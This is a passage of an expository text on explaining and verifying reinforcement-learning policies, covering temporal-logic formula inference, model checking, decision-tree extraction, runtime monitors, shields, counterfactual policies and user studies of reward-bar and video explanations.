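Without negative examples, the obvious way to score a formula, by the share of the policy's runs that satisfy it, gives the highest scores to formulas that exclude almost nothing. Suppose a robot's predicates are "at the goal", "in a hazard" and "touching the vase". The formula "eventually at the goal, or in a hazard, or not touching the vase" is true of any run in which the robot is clear of the vase for at least one moment. A robot that drives straight to the goal and one that never moves would both score 100 percent. Yuasa and colleagues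 call such a formula a catch-all and give "eventually do anything" as an example.

Their alternative is to train a new policy to satisfy the formula, then check whether it acts like the target policy, the one they want to explain. Almost any behaviour satisfies a catch-all formula, so a policy trained on one has almost nothing to learn and should act quite differently from the target.

### From a formula to a policy

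Each candidate formula combines a task that the agent eventually achieves with a constraint that it always respects, the form that TLNet later used. A program converts the formula into an automaton, a small diagram for tracking a run's progress. For "eventually at the goal, and never in a hazard or touching the vase", the automaton needs three states: goal not yet reached, task done, and rule broken. The last is a trap because the robot cannot undo a violation.

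The reward is based on robustness, the margin by which a condition is met or missed. Suppose "at the goal" means within 0.3 m. If the robot gets to 0.1 m with no hazard or vase nearby, the automaton moves to "task done" and the robot earns the margin, 0.2. If "in a hazard" means within 0.2 m and the robot gets to 0.05 m, it loses 0.15. While the automaton stays in the same state, the robot earns nothing in the simpler version of the reward. In a denser version, it receives a fraction of the margin for the automaton's best available move. At 1.3 m from the goal the margin is −1, so with a fraction of 0.1 the robot loses 0.1 at each step and can reduce that loss by getting closer.

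The researchers then train a policy on this reward with a standard algorithm. Since two training runs can end in different but equally good policies, they train three per formula in two of their test environments and one per formula in the third. The paper gives two different rules for choosing among the three. In the text, the chosen policy is the one whose actions vary most, while in the pseudocode it is the one closest to the target, so each formula is judged by its most favourable run. The program also discards any formula whose policy earns an average return of 0.05 or less, because the agent probably can't satisfy it.

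### Comparing action probabilities

To compare the new policy with the target, the program samples states at random, leaving out those in which the candidate's rule is already broken. In each state it calculates the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ:

divergence = sum over actions of p × log(p / q)

Here p is the new policy's probability for an action and q is the target's. The formula's score is a weighted average of the divergences, and lower is better. Each state's weight is proportional to

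1 − (entropy of the target's action probabilities / highest possible entropy)

Entropy measures how evenly the probabilities are spread. A state where the target is equally likely to take any action gets a weight of zero, and a state where it always takes the same action gets the most weight. States are weighted this way because a disagreement reveals little about the target's aims where the target has no strong preference.

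In this invented example, a car can only brake or carry on, and two candidate formulas have produced policies A and B:

| State | Target brakes | Weight | A brakes | Divergence of A | B brakes | Divergence of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck close ahead | 95% | 0.86 | 90% | 0.02 | 70% | 0.32 |
| Truck far ahead | 30% | 0.14 | 80% | 0.53 | 30% | 0 |

With these weights, A scores 0.09 and B scores 0.28, so A's formula is the better explanation. With a plain average, A would score 0.28 and B 0.16, so B's formula would be rated better.

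### One change at a time

Training policies for every formula would take too long, so the program searches among them. It writes each formula, which must include every predicate, as a string of zeros and ones. Three digits per predicate record whether the formula negates it, whether it belongs to the task or the constraint, and which of two groups it is in. Two more digits record how "and" and "or" join the groups.

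A search starts from a random formula, scores every formula that differs from it by one digit, and moves to the best. Changing one digit can turn "never touching the vase" into "always touching the vase", or move the vase from the constraint to the task. If no neighbour is better, the program swaps the "and" and "or" structure of the neighbours and tries again. If that fails, it explores around the best few neighbours, even though they are worse than the current formula, because they may lead to a better one. If this also fails, the search ends. The program runs several searches and returns the best formula overall.

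### Recovering a known formula

Yuasa and colleagues first trained target policies on formulas they had chosen, so they could check the answers. In capture the flag, the blue agent had to reach the red flag while the red agent was not at the blue flag, and stay away from the red agent except in blue territory, where blue usually wins a fight. In the parking task, a car had to reach its space without hitting a wall or another car. The navigation robot had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards and a vase.

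| Environment | Searches that found the true formula | Its score | Best score of a wrong formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the flag | 2 of 10 | 0.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.46 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Parking | 3 of 8 | 0.00 | 4.61 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Navigation | 6 of 8 | 0.00 | 2.64 × 10⁻⁴ |

The paper's text reports eight successes for navigation, but its results show a different formula for two of the searches. Most of the searches in the first two environments got stuck. Because the program keeps the best result, it still returned the true formula in all three environments.

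These tests were easier than explaining an ordinary policy because the target had trained on exactly the reward that the program builds for the right formula. The scores of 0.00 are surprisingly low, since two networks trained separately almost never end up with identical probabilities. The matching policy may have started from the same random numbers as the target.

The runners-up show that a good score doesn't guarantee a sensible explanation. In capture the flag, blue's task under the best wrong formula was to leave its own territory, with no requirement to reach the flag. In parking, the car's task under the best wrong formula was to get close to the other car. Yuasa and colleagues suggest that this captures occasional collisions in which the car fails to reach its space. But the formula treats the collision as the car's aim, so it looks more like the result of a search that got stuck.

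The researchers also removed parts of the method one at a time: the weights, the swapping of "and" and "or", and the exploration beyond worse neighbours. None of the reduced versions found the true formula. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because even the full method succeeded in only one in five capture-the-flag searches. At that rate, ten searches would all fail about 11 percent of the time.

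### What a search costs

The researchers count 640 possible formulas for capture the flag. The first successful search covered 52 of them (8.13 percent), or 156 training runs at three policies per formula. The ten searches covered 529 formulas in total, or 1,587 training runs if the program never reuses a result from an earlier search.

The share of formulas covered is probably even smaller. Under the rules above, three predicates allow 96 formulas, which matches the published figure for parking, but four allow 1,408 rather than the published 640. The count of 640 seems to omit formulas that mix "and" with "or" among three predicates, although three of the ten searches ended on such a formula. Five predicates would allow 15,360 formulas, and TLNet's test environments had eight or ten predicates.

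With few predicates, the search may take no less computation than scoring every formula. The eight parking searches scored 257 formulas in total, although only 96 exist. Scoring each of the 96 once would have taken less computation and could not have got stuck.

### The robot and the vase

In a harder test, the navigation robot had trained on an ordinary reward, which depended on its distance from the goal and on whether it reached the goal or a hazard. The robot reached the goal about 60 percent of the time. It occasionally hit the vase, which the reward did not penalise. The eight searches ended on three formulas:

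| Formula | Searches | Score (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| Eventually at the goal or not touching the vase; never in a hazard | 1 | 3.0501 |
| Eventually not at the goal; never in a hazard and touching the vase at once | 5 | 3.0504 |
| Eventually at the goal or in a hazard; never touching the vase | 2 | 3.0508 |

Yuasa and colleagues consider the winning formula reasonable. The policy had learned to avoid hazards but often missed the goal, and the method must include every predicate, even the one for the vase. But unless the robot starts against the vase, the task in this formula is complete at the first moment, and the formula then requires only that the robot avoid hazards. "Eventually at the goal, and never in a hazard" would describe the policy better, but it isn't among the candidates because it omits the vase.

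The runner-up formula requires almost nothing. A robot that starts away from the goal completes its task immediately, and the constraint forbids only touching the vase while in a hazard. Yet this formula scores just 0.01 percent worse than the winner. The third formula scores about 0.02 percent worse, although it is false of the target policy, which sometimes touches the vase.

In this environment the researchers trained only one policy per formula, so nobody knows how much the scores would change if they trained another. A change of one part in 10,000 could produce a different winner. The scores also seem too small to take at face value. A divergence of 3 × 10⁻⁴ is about the difference between choosing an action 50 percent of the time and choosing it 51 percent of the time. Policies trained on such different rules are unlikely to be that similar to the target, so the program may scale its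 scores in some further way.

A developer should therefore treat the three formulas as tied. Roy and colleagues gave PriTL its minimum gap of 0.05 so that such tiny differences, such as a slightly more slippery route, don't become the explanation. If several of the shortest formulas do equally well, PriTL returns them all.

The developer could also use recorded runs to break the tie by looking, as Roy and Huang do, for a run that distinguishes the formulas. A run that enters a hazard without touching the vase would do this, since the winner forbids it and the runner-up allows it. If the target almost never produces such a run, the developer has a reason beyond the score to prefer the winner.

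### What the probabilities add and what retraining assumes

A run records that the car chose LEFT, but not whether the policy gave LEFT a probability of 51 or 99 percent. A developer can't easily estimate this by counting, because on a road with continuous positions the car hardly ever meets exactly the same situation twice. A developer with access to the policy can get the probability with one query. But the method may also sample states that the target policy never visits. As with behaviour measures, the probabilities in those states can be arbitrary, and the method gives extra weight to states where one action happens to have a high probability.

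Retraining adds assumptions. Yuasa and colleagues assume that the target policy is close to optimal for some formula and doesn't change over time. If a car has a bad habit because its training stopped early, a well-trained policy for the right formula won't share the habit, so the right formula will score worse than it should.

The method also assumes that a policy trained on a formula will learn the goal the formula describes, an assumption that goal misgeneralization breaks. Suppose a developer wants to explain the CoinRun agent and trains the candidate policies on the original levels, where the coin is always by the wall. A candidate trained on "eventually at the coin" would probably learn to run to the right, as the target agent did. The two would match closely, and the program would wrongly identify the coin as the agent's goal. Moving the coin in the candidates' training levels should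 avoid this error, but the developer would have to think of doing so. None of the three test environments included a target that had learned the wrong goal.

### Several descriptions of one policy

Even with perfect training, different formulas can lead to the same policy, just as different rewards can. For example, if red never gets past blue's defences, adding "red is never at the blue flag" to the constraint doesn't change how blue should play.

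In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) work out how much of a task an observer can recover from action probabilities, without training a policy for each candidate. They describe a task by a reward machine, which is like the automaton above but with a reward attached to each move between its states. Two machines are policy-equivalent if the best policies for them have the same action probabilities after every possible history, so an observer can't tell them apart by studying the policy.

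The method looks for histories that change what the agent does. In one example, an agent patrols four rooms in the order A, B, C, D. From the same square, it heads for B if it has visited only A, and for C if it has visited A and then B. The two histories must therefore have put the machine in different states. The program collects thousands of such pairs and gives them to a solver, which finds the smallest machine that puts the two histories in each pair in different states. This rules out the trivial machine with only one state. For the patrol, the solver took less than a second and found six machines, all identical to the true one except for the names of their states.

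Another example has no such clear answer. A robot has to stack blocks in arrangement a and then b without passing through a bad arrangement, d. If it succeeds, it earns 1 point at every step from then on. If it passes through d, it gets 0.2 points once and nothing afterwards. In both cases its later actions don't affect its reward, so it acts at random, and its action probabilities don't show whether it succeeded. More than 1,000 machines with up to four states fit the policy. Only one three-state machine fits, not counting renamed copies, but the true machine has four states. Choosing the simplest machine apparently merges success with the failure that the designers wanted the robot to avoid.

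The method needs a complete model of a small environment, exact action probabilities and an optimal policy that keeps its choices varied. It would also reveal little about the highway car's policy, which receives only the current observation. History never changes what that policy does in a given situation, so a machine with one state would fit it.

### Explaining without retraining

PriTL trains no new policies, and each of its comparisons of tasks on the frozen lake took 2 to 24 seconds. The slowest comparison checked 476 formulas. Even with access to complete policies and a model of the lake, PriTL didn't always find a single answer. For the policies that had learned to settle at campsite a, it returned two formulas with the same threshold, "settles at a for good" and "keeps returning to a".

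*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) infers a demonstrator's intent with a planner rather than by training policies. It credits a condition according to how much otherwise plausible, low-cost behaviour it rules out. "At the goal or not touching the vase" would get almost no credit, because nearly every sensible route satisfies it. This rule addresses the catch-all problem directly, whereas the policy comparison relies on a badly specified policy behaving differently.

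A developer might also train one general policy that can follow any formula, and then give it each candidate formula in turn. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2026) describes such a policy, which carries out LTL instructions that were not used in its training. The policy requires as input which predicates are true at each moment, but a developer who searches for formulas has to supply that information anyway.

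Constraints could be a problem for this shortcut, because half of every explanation in Yuasa and colleagues' search is a constraint. *SpecRLBench* (2026) compares five methods for training such policies and finds that only one models safety constraints explicitly. Two others rely on a threshold that is hard to set, because the right value may differ between formulas. If the general policy follows constraints badly, it will act differently from the target even when the formula is correct, and the search will reject the right explanation.

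## How is a learned policy checked against a logical rule?

A formula fitted to recorded runs describes those runs, and the policy may break it on the next one. In the highway example, a decision tree returned "always more than 5 m from the car ahead" although the policy had broken that rule in one of its ten drives. A violation of a fitted formula shows that the description is wrong, but if an engineer imposes the same formula as a requirement, a violation shows that something is wrong with the policy.

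Verification means checking that a policy obeys a written rule, and validation means checking that the rule expresses what people want. A car that follows a truck at 30 m/s with a gap of 6 m passes verification against a rule that requires a gap of at least 5 m. But the rule fails validation, because the car covers those 6 m in a fifth of a second and would probably hit the truck if the truck braked hard.

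The methods for verifying a policy differ in how much they establish and in what they need besides a correct rule:

| Method | What it establishes | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Model checking | The exact probability of a violation in a model | A model of everything that can happen |
| Reachability analysis, certificates | No violation from a given set of starting states | Usually a model of the robot's motion, and a network the tool can handle |
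| Statistical testing | A limit on the failure rate under the tested conditions | Many independent runs |
| Runtime monitoring | Whether the current run has broken the rule so far | Reliable sensing of the predicates |
| Shielding | No action above a chosen level of risk, if a safer one exists | A model and reliable sensing |

### Calculating the probability of failure

Suppose that at each step a robot has a 0.19 chance of reaching its goal, a 0.01 chance of entering a hazard and a 0.80 chance of doing neither. The rule is "no hazard until the goal", and p is the probability that a run satisfies it. After the first step, the robot has either finished or, with probability 0.80, is in the same position as before:

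p = 0.19 + 0.80 × p

This gives p = 0.19 / 0.20 = 0.95. A model checker solves equations like this for every state at once, so the answer covers runs of every length, including rare ones that a tester might never see. It can also compute the probability of reaching the goal safely within a deadline. For ten steps, this is 0.95 × (1 − 0.80¹⁰), or about 0.85.

The calculated value of p is exact for the model, but the model may be wrong. If the real chance of entering the hazard is 0.02 and the chance of neither event is 0.79, p falls to 0.19 / 0.21, or about 0.905, so a small error in the hazard probability nearly doubles the failure rate.

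*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that makes this calculation for trained neural networks. The developer supplies a model that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. Starting from the first state, the tool runs the network to get its action, adds every state that this action can lead to, and repeats this for each new state. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which only chance determines what happens next. A model checker called Storm then calculates the probabilities. Because the tool needs only the network's actions, it works with networks of any design.

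In a taxi simulation with 8,576 states, the trained policy could reach only 252 and had zero probability of running out of fuel. On a frozen lake where only a third of moves go in the intended direction, another policy had a 0.18 probability of falling into the water. The tool can also allow for poor sensors. If a fuel gauge can't distinguish levels 8, 9 and 10, the tool permits any action the policy would choose at those levels and calculates the best and worst cases.

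Following only one policy makes the model smaller, but it can still be too large to check. In a task with two obstacles on a 10-by-10 grid, the full model had 119 million transitions between states, and Storm ran out of memory on a laptop. The chain for the policy alone had 29 million transitions. The tool took 52 minutes to build it, and Storm could then check it. On a 12-by-12 grid, the check failed.

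### A verified policy with a doubtful habit

*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) applies the tool to a simulation of treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The simulation is based on about 17,000 patient records and has 717 states and 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure.

Storm first calculated the limits on what any policy could achieve. The probability of survival lies between 0.633 for the worst policy and 0.8751 for the best. No policy can reduce the probability of a period of low blood pressure below 0.5274. These limits help explain a policy because they separate what it causes from what would happen under any policy. If a doctor asks why the policy so often lets blood pressure fall, part of the answer is that the probability of this is above one half under every policy.

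The trained policy's survival probability was 0.8751, the best possible. This result is less impressive because the policy had begun by imitating an optimal one, and during its later training a program replaced every action that wasn't optimal. Gross then removed the policy's inputs one at a time and recalculated the survival probability. The amount of fluid the patient had received in the previous four hours mattered most. A second method ranked this input first in 93.4 percent of states.

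Gross suspects that the policy mostly continues or adjusts the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. Alternatively, the last dose may help the network identify which of the 717 states it is in. Relying on the last dose in either way is harmless in the simulation but could fail with patients unlike those in the records. The survival figure can't show this reliance because it measures only how well the policy does.

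Two other papers named after the tool apply it to bridge maintenance (*COOL-MC*, 2026) and to stocks of blood platelets (*COOL-MC*, 2026).

### Replacing the network with a tree

Another approach is to copy the policy into a form that is easier to check. VIPER, from *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), trains a decision tree to imitate a network. It collects situations from simulated runs, labels each with the action the network would take, and fits a tree to the labels. It repeats this for several rounds, adding the new situations to the old ones, and keeps the best tree.

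The tree will make some mistakes, so VIPER gives more weight to states where mistakes do more harm. *MAVIPER* (2022), which extends the method to teams of agents, gives a state's weight as its value minus the lowest Q-value there. For an agent that always takes its best action, this equals the importance score that HIGHLIGHTS uses to choose film clips. A PPO agent has no Q-values, so VIPER uses the logarithms of its action probabilities instead.

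Each branch of the tree compares one feature with a number, which makes the tree much easier to analyse than a network. The verification procedure in the 2018 paper found a counterexample, a case in which a tree failed to meet its requirement. But a proof about the tree doesn't cover the network, which may act differently in the situation that matters, so the developer has to use the tree as the policy to benefit from the proof.

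A tree that a program can check may still be too large for a person to follow. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticizes VIPER's deeper trees for this. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best possible balance between size and performance.

### Robots in continuous space

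A real robot can be in infinitely many positions, so a program can't examine them one by one. Reachability analysis works with regions instead. It starts with a region that contains all the starting positions, then calculates a region certain to contain every position the robot could reach one step later, and so on. If none of the regions touches a hazard, the robot is safe whichever of those positions it starts from. The calculated regions are larger than the true ones, and the excess tends to grow with each step, so a safe policy can fail the check.

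A second approach looks for a certificate, a function whose properties guarantee safety. For a car behind a truck, the function might be the car's stopping distance minus the gap. If it starts below zero and the policy never lets it rise to zero, the car always has room to stop. Researchers often train a neural network to find such a function, but the result may lack the required properties in situations that training didn't cover, so some use a solver to check the certificate too.

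In their survey, Manganaris and colleagues conclude that the size of systems and networks is still the main obstacle to verification. Reachability methods that rely on exact models have mostly been demonstrated in small simulations, such as those of quadrotors and simplified cars. Many verification tools accept only fairly simple networks, while the newest robot policies use transformers and diffusion models, which researchers have only begun to verify. They expect progress to come from accepting weaker guarantees, such as a high probability of safety over a short period.

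### What 500 successful runs establish

Testing requires only a way to run the policy and tell whether it broke the rule, so it needs no model. Suppose a robot completes 500 independent test runs without a failure. If its true failure rate were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.006, so the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.6 percent. Lowering that limit to one failure in 10,000 runs would take about 30,000 runs without a failure.

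The limit on the failure rate applies only to the conditions tested. If an agent reaches the coin in 500 of the original CoinRun levels, where the coin is at the wall, its failure rate on such levels is below 0.6 percent. The result gives no limit for levels with the coin elsewhere.

Random tests are also inefficient at finding rare failures. Falsification deliberately searches for a failing run, often by steering towards low robustness. It works with almost any policy and simulator, and one failing run proves that the policy can break the rule. But an unsuccessful search doesn't prove that the policy always follows the rule, and it gives no failure rate.

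### Monitors and rule status

A runtime monitor evaluates the rule while the robot is working, and can stop the robot or call a person if the rule is broken. It can detect a violation of "always more than 5 m away" as soon as it happens, but can't confirm that the rule holds until the run is over. For "eventually at the goal", it can confirm success when the robot arrives, but can't declare failure while time remains. Some monitors also predict the next few seconds, so they can warn before a violation.

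A monitor's accuracy depends on how accurate its predicates are. If the car's sensors measure a gap of 4 m as 6 m, the monitor will miss the violation. Other monitors use no written rule and check for signs of trouble, such as situations unlike those in training. Researchers have used these monitors on real robot arms, but their output is less precise about what went wrong.

Brindise, Posada-Moreno and colleagues (2024), in *Pointwise-in-Time Diagnostics for Reinforcement Learning During Training and Runtime*, give more detail than "obeyed" or "broken". At each moment of a run, their method assigns a rule one of four statuses:

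- Active: the run obeys the rule, and what happens next still matters to it.
- Satisfied: the rule has just been completed.
- Inactive: the rule currently requires nothing more.
- Violated: the run doesn't obey the rule.

They used these statuses to follow an agent's training in a treasure hunt. The agent earned 50 points for collecting a key, 50 for opening a door and 100 for reaching the treasure. The rule was "whenever the agent has the key, it eventually opens the door". After 20 rounds of training, the agent got the key in 21 of 25 runs but opened the door in only one of them. After 40 rounds, it completed the sequence in 11 of 25. The average reward rose over this period, but the average alone doesn't show which step the agent had learned.

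In a Minecraft run of 3,400 steps, a user could pick any moment and ask about progress. At step 600, the rule about making a stone pickaxe was still active, and its parts showed that the agent had a stick but no cobblestone. The method shows what the agent had yet to do, but not why it chose its next action. It also needs the complete run, so for now it works only on recordings.

### Shields

A shield prevents violations by blocking unsafe actions before the agent can take them. Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues brought the idea to reinforcement learning in 2018. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) presents shields that also explain what they block.

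To build a shield, a program uses a model to calculate the risk of every action in every state. The risk is the probability of a later violation if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible:

risk of an action = sum over next states of (probability of the state × lowest risk achievable from it)

An action might lead to a state with a risk of 0.05 nine times in ten and to a state with a risk of 0.5 the rest of the time. The action's risk is then 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.095, so the shield would block it if the limit were 0.075. If every action exceeds the limit, the shield allows only the safest.

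A limit above zero applies to each action, not to the whole run. Suppose an action has a 5 percent chance of causing a crash, and the agent could stay safe afterwards. The shield allows it each time, because 0.05 is below 0.075. An agent that takes it 20 times has a 64 percent chance of crashing (1 − 0.95²⁰). A limit of zero avoids this problem if the agent starts in a state from which it can stay safe.

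Shields are usually large tables of permitted actions, which are about as hard to read as a neural network. Rieder and colleagues summarise them in three steps. One decision tree classifies the situation as safe, critical, dangerous or already unsafe. A second tree shows which actions the shield allows in that situation, and why. For a blocked action, the program can also list the most likely ways that action would lead to a violation. In one example, a car at position 3 approaches an object at position 7. If the car keeps its speed, it will be at position 5 after one step, and from there it would hit the object even if it braked.

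The researchers tested the method on a version of the highway simulator with two or three lanes and a required distance of 20 m. With three lanes and variable speed, the shield's table had 232,216 entries. A single tree for the whole table had 555 nodes, while the new method's first tree had 57 and its second about 45 on average. They use tree size as their measure of clarity and haven't yet tested the trees with people.

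If the shield allows only braking, it fully explains why the car brakes. If it allows three actions and blocks two, it explains why the car didn't take the two it blocks, but the network still chooses among the other three. An agent that trains behind a shield may never learn to avoid the blocked actions, so its good record may depend on keeping the shield.

### What would the agent do under another rule?

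A user who sees an agent ignore some treasure may want to know what it would do if it had to collect it. Lequen, Legrand-Lixon and Saulières (2026), in *Generating Explainable Counterfactual Policies through Temporal Logic Queries*, answer such questions with new policies that stay close to the original. The user writes a preference in temporal logic, such as "eventually at the treasure". The program then trains with a separate reward for each aim:

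- For staying close to the original policy, it gives 1 point for each action that matches and deducts 5 for each that doesn't.
- For a preference that something should happen, it gives 1 point when it happens.
- For a preference that something should never happen, it deducts 1 point the first time it does.

The method looks for every policy that can't do better on one aim without doing worse on another. It doesn't add the rewards for these aims together, because the user may not know how much each should count. On a map with cliffs, given the preferences "collect the treasure" and "never go next to a cliff", it found four policies: the original, one for each preference, and one for both. When the treasure lay beside a cliff, it found only three, so the user can see that the two preferences conflict.

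In a restaurant simulation, a waiter serves two tables, waits for both to become dirty and then clears them, taking 27 steps. Under a second policy, required never to let both tables be dirty at the same time, the waiter clears one table before serving the other and finishes in 25 steps, which shows that the original policy wastes time.

These policies show what a preference would change, but not why the original agent acted as it did. The program isn't given the original reward, so it counts the actions a preference changes instead of measuring the reward lost. A single changed action could lose much more reward than ten others. The method has also been tested only in small worlds, of 54 to 576 states, where nothing happens by chance. For the cliff maps, the researchers wrote the original policy themselves.

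An apparent slip in the paper shows how easily a rule can go wrong. One of its diagrams correctly shows a penalty for spending two consecutive moments next to a cliff, but the formula printed for it, G(not safe and next not safe), lacks a "not". A model checker given the printed formula would approve only policies that keep the agent in danger at every moment.

### Rewards written in logic

If designers train an agent on the rule itself, the same rule defines the reward and serves as the explanation. Li, Vasile and Belta (2016) did this in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* by using a formula's robustness as the reward for a whole run. They taught a Baxter robot to put bread in a toaster with a rule that can be paraphrased as "never hit the table or the toaster, eventually reach the slot, keep the gripper closed until then, and keep it open afterwards."

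The resulting policy succeeded in all ten trials. A policy trained on a conventional reward, a weighted sum of distances and gripper position, never learned when to let go of the bread. The researchers had tuned the reward's weights by hand, but a thorough search for better ones wasn't feasible on a physical robot.

In the highway reward, points for speed can make up for a crash. A logical reward prevents this within a run, because robustness takes the smaller of two margins, so extra speed can't make up for a broken rule. But high scores on other runs still can, because training raises the average. For example, if one car scores 1 on every run and another scores 4 on nine runs out of ten and −10 on the tenth, the second car has the higher average, 2.6, although it breaks the rule on a tenth of its runs. The choice of units matters here too, and Li and colleagues had to rescale the gripper's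 margins by hand to match the others.

Designers must also connect the words in a formula to the robot's measurements, usually by writing separate code for each predicate. *Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues, 2026) lets designers write the measurements into the formula itself. "At the pick-up point" becomes (x − x₀)² + (y − y₀)² < r², and a general-purpose solver checks whether it is true. This avoids separate predicate code that might not match the rule people read.

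The agent in this system is rewarded only for completing the task, so at first it may never receive any reward to learn from. To address this, the researchers reused failed runs. They treated the place where a run ended as if it had been the goal, and they replayed each step as if the agent had been at a different stage of the task. In the hardest of four parking tasks, only both methods together produced a successful policy. An agent can therefore fail to learn to follow a rule even when the rule is clear. Manganaris and colleagues cite a proof that, for all but the simplest LTL goals, no algorithm can guarantee nearly optimal behaviour after a limited amount of experience.

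Designers can also write the wrong rule. Olivieri and colleagues express the task of driving a car to point A and then point B as F(at A and F(at B)), along with a limit on where the car may go. This formula also accepts a car that visits B, then A, then B again. Li and colleagues ruled out such routes in a similar task by also forbidding the robot to visit a later goal before an earlier one. Other rules are too easy to satisfy. In an example from Manganaris and colleagues, a robot must keep returning to its charging station, and if it has no other task, its best policy is to stay there.

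Even a correct rule doesn't prevent goal misgeneralization. An agent trained on "eventually at the coin" in the original CoinRun levels would probably still learn to run to the right, and it would pass any check that used the same levels.

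## Do these explanations help people judge an agent correctly?

An explanation can be accurate and still give its reader the wrong idea of the agent, so researchers need to test explanations on people, but few do. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports that one survey of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning found user studies in only 16. The most useful of these studies give people a task with a correct answer, because people often like explanations that don't help them.

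### Reward bars in a strategy game

Anderson and colleagues recruited 124 people at Oregon State University, excluding computer science students and anyone who had taken an AI course. The participants followed an agent through 14 decisions in a game where it had to choose which of four objects to attack. Each time, they predicted its target and then saw its choice. One group also saw reward bars, a chart of the agent's Q-values split by type of reward. A second group saw saliency maps, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. At the end, everyone described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers graded the descriptions.

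Only the group with both explanations scored significantly higher than the group with neither. When the researchers pooled the groups, people who had seen reward bars did better than people who had not. Saliency maps had a weaker effect, which fell short of the usual threshold for significance. The two explanations also drew attention to different things. Of the 46 people who wrote that the agent maximises its score, 36 had seen reward bars. Of the 15 who noticed that it behaved differently when it was about to die, 10 had seen saliency maps.

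This agent's estimates included a large penalty for harming friendly units, although it almost never attacked them. Eight people noticed the error, and all eight had seen the reward bars. The bars can therefore help people find a fault in an agent's estimates, but most of the about 60 people who saw them missed this one.

People who described the agent better did not reliably predict it better. At three of the 14 decisions, the group with both explanations made the worst predictions and the group with neither made the best. At one of these, a participant without explanations correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while some of those with both tried to consider everything they had seen. At another decision, everyone who had only the reward bars predicted wrongly, apparently because they overlooked how much weight the agent gave its own health. The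 group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

### How much of the reward to show

Too much detail is also a problem when people try to understand a reward function. In *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications*, people understood a reward less well and had a higher workload when it had more features. Full or nearly full information about the reward also increased their workload. Abstractions improved understanding more than any other kind of explanation except direct information, and they reduced workload when the reward was complex.

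In further experiments, Sanneman and colleagues found that people's understanding is related to how informative an explanation is, and their workload to how complex it is. Their method for grouping features trades off informativeness against complexity, so a developer has some reason to adjust the trade-off for different readers. Sanneman (2023), in *Transparent Value Alignment*, adds that an abstraction that suits one task or reader may not suit another.

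Sanneman also tested several measures of how well a person's idea of a reward matches an agent's, and found that they reflect two separate things: whether the features and weights match, and whether the resulting policies match. For example, a passenger could memorise the highway formula, and so know the weights, but still wrongly expect the car to avoid crashes above all.

### Reward bars against film summaries

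*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of explanation directly. Participants saw either moments that HIGHLIGHTS selected for importance or moments chosen at random from recorded runs. In each group, some watched the moments as short videos, and the rest saw still images with reward bars.

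The participants then compared the agent's priorities two at a time, deciding, for example, whether a car put more weight on speed or on being in the right-hand lane, or weighted them equally. With three answers to choose from, guessing would be right about a third of the time. After screening, 127 people judged four highway agents and 159 judged three Pac-Man agents. The highway agents had different rewards. One, called "Fast and Furious", earned 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lane and 1 for being in the right-hand lane.

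Reward bars made people more accurate in both games. HIGHLIGHTS videos did better than random ones only in Pac-Man, and people with reward bars did about equally well overall with either kind of video. Combining HIGHLIGHTS with reward bars may have helped with harder cases. For "Fast and Furious", people with reward bars got 55 percent right with HIGHLIGHTS videos and 44 percent with random ones, though the margins of error for these two figures overlap widely. Without reward bars, people got 26 percent right with HIGHLIGHTS videos and 18 percent with random ones.

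Participants who received reward bars did not see the video, so the study doesn't show what happens when a developer adds bars to a video. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) tested this combination with a different kind of video, called COViz. It shows the agent's car in green, and a red rectangle marks where the car would have gone over the next few steps if it had started with its second-best action.

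The participants judged three of the same highway agents. In the first study, 115 people each saw one kind of explanation. In the second, 49 people each saw reward bars, COViz and the two combined.

| Explanation | Correct, first study | Correct, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Video summary only | 31% | not tested |
| COViz | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| COViz and reward bars | 64% | 63% |

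Neither study found a significant difference between COViz and reward bars, but combining them was clearly better than using either alone. Some of the gain may come from extra bars, because the paper's description suggests that the combination showed bars for both actions, while the bars-only version showed them only for the chosen action. Practice may also have helped in the second study, which always showed the combination last, but the first study didn't have that problem and its result was almost the same.

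People's preferences did not match how much the explanations helped them. In the second study, 53 percent ranked the combination last, although it led to the most correct answers, and 57 percent ranked COViz first, although it led to the fewest. Ratings of confidence and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the explanations in either study.

### What counted as a correct answer

The questions in these studies were easy to answer from reward bars. To decide whether a car preferred speed or the right-hand lane, a participant could pick the taller of the two bars with those labels. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that reward decomposition may have suited their task too well. None of the questions asked what the car would do in a new situation, or whether it was safe.

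The researchers also used the reward weights to decide the correct answers for the highway agents. If an agent had learned priorities that differed from those weights, a participant who correctly identified the agent's actual priorities from the video would have lost marks. Neither paper reports such an agent, but the scoring could not have detected one.

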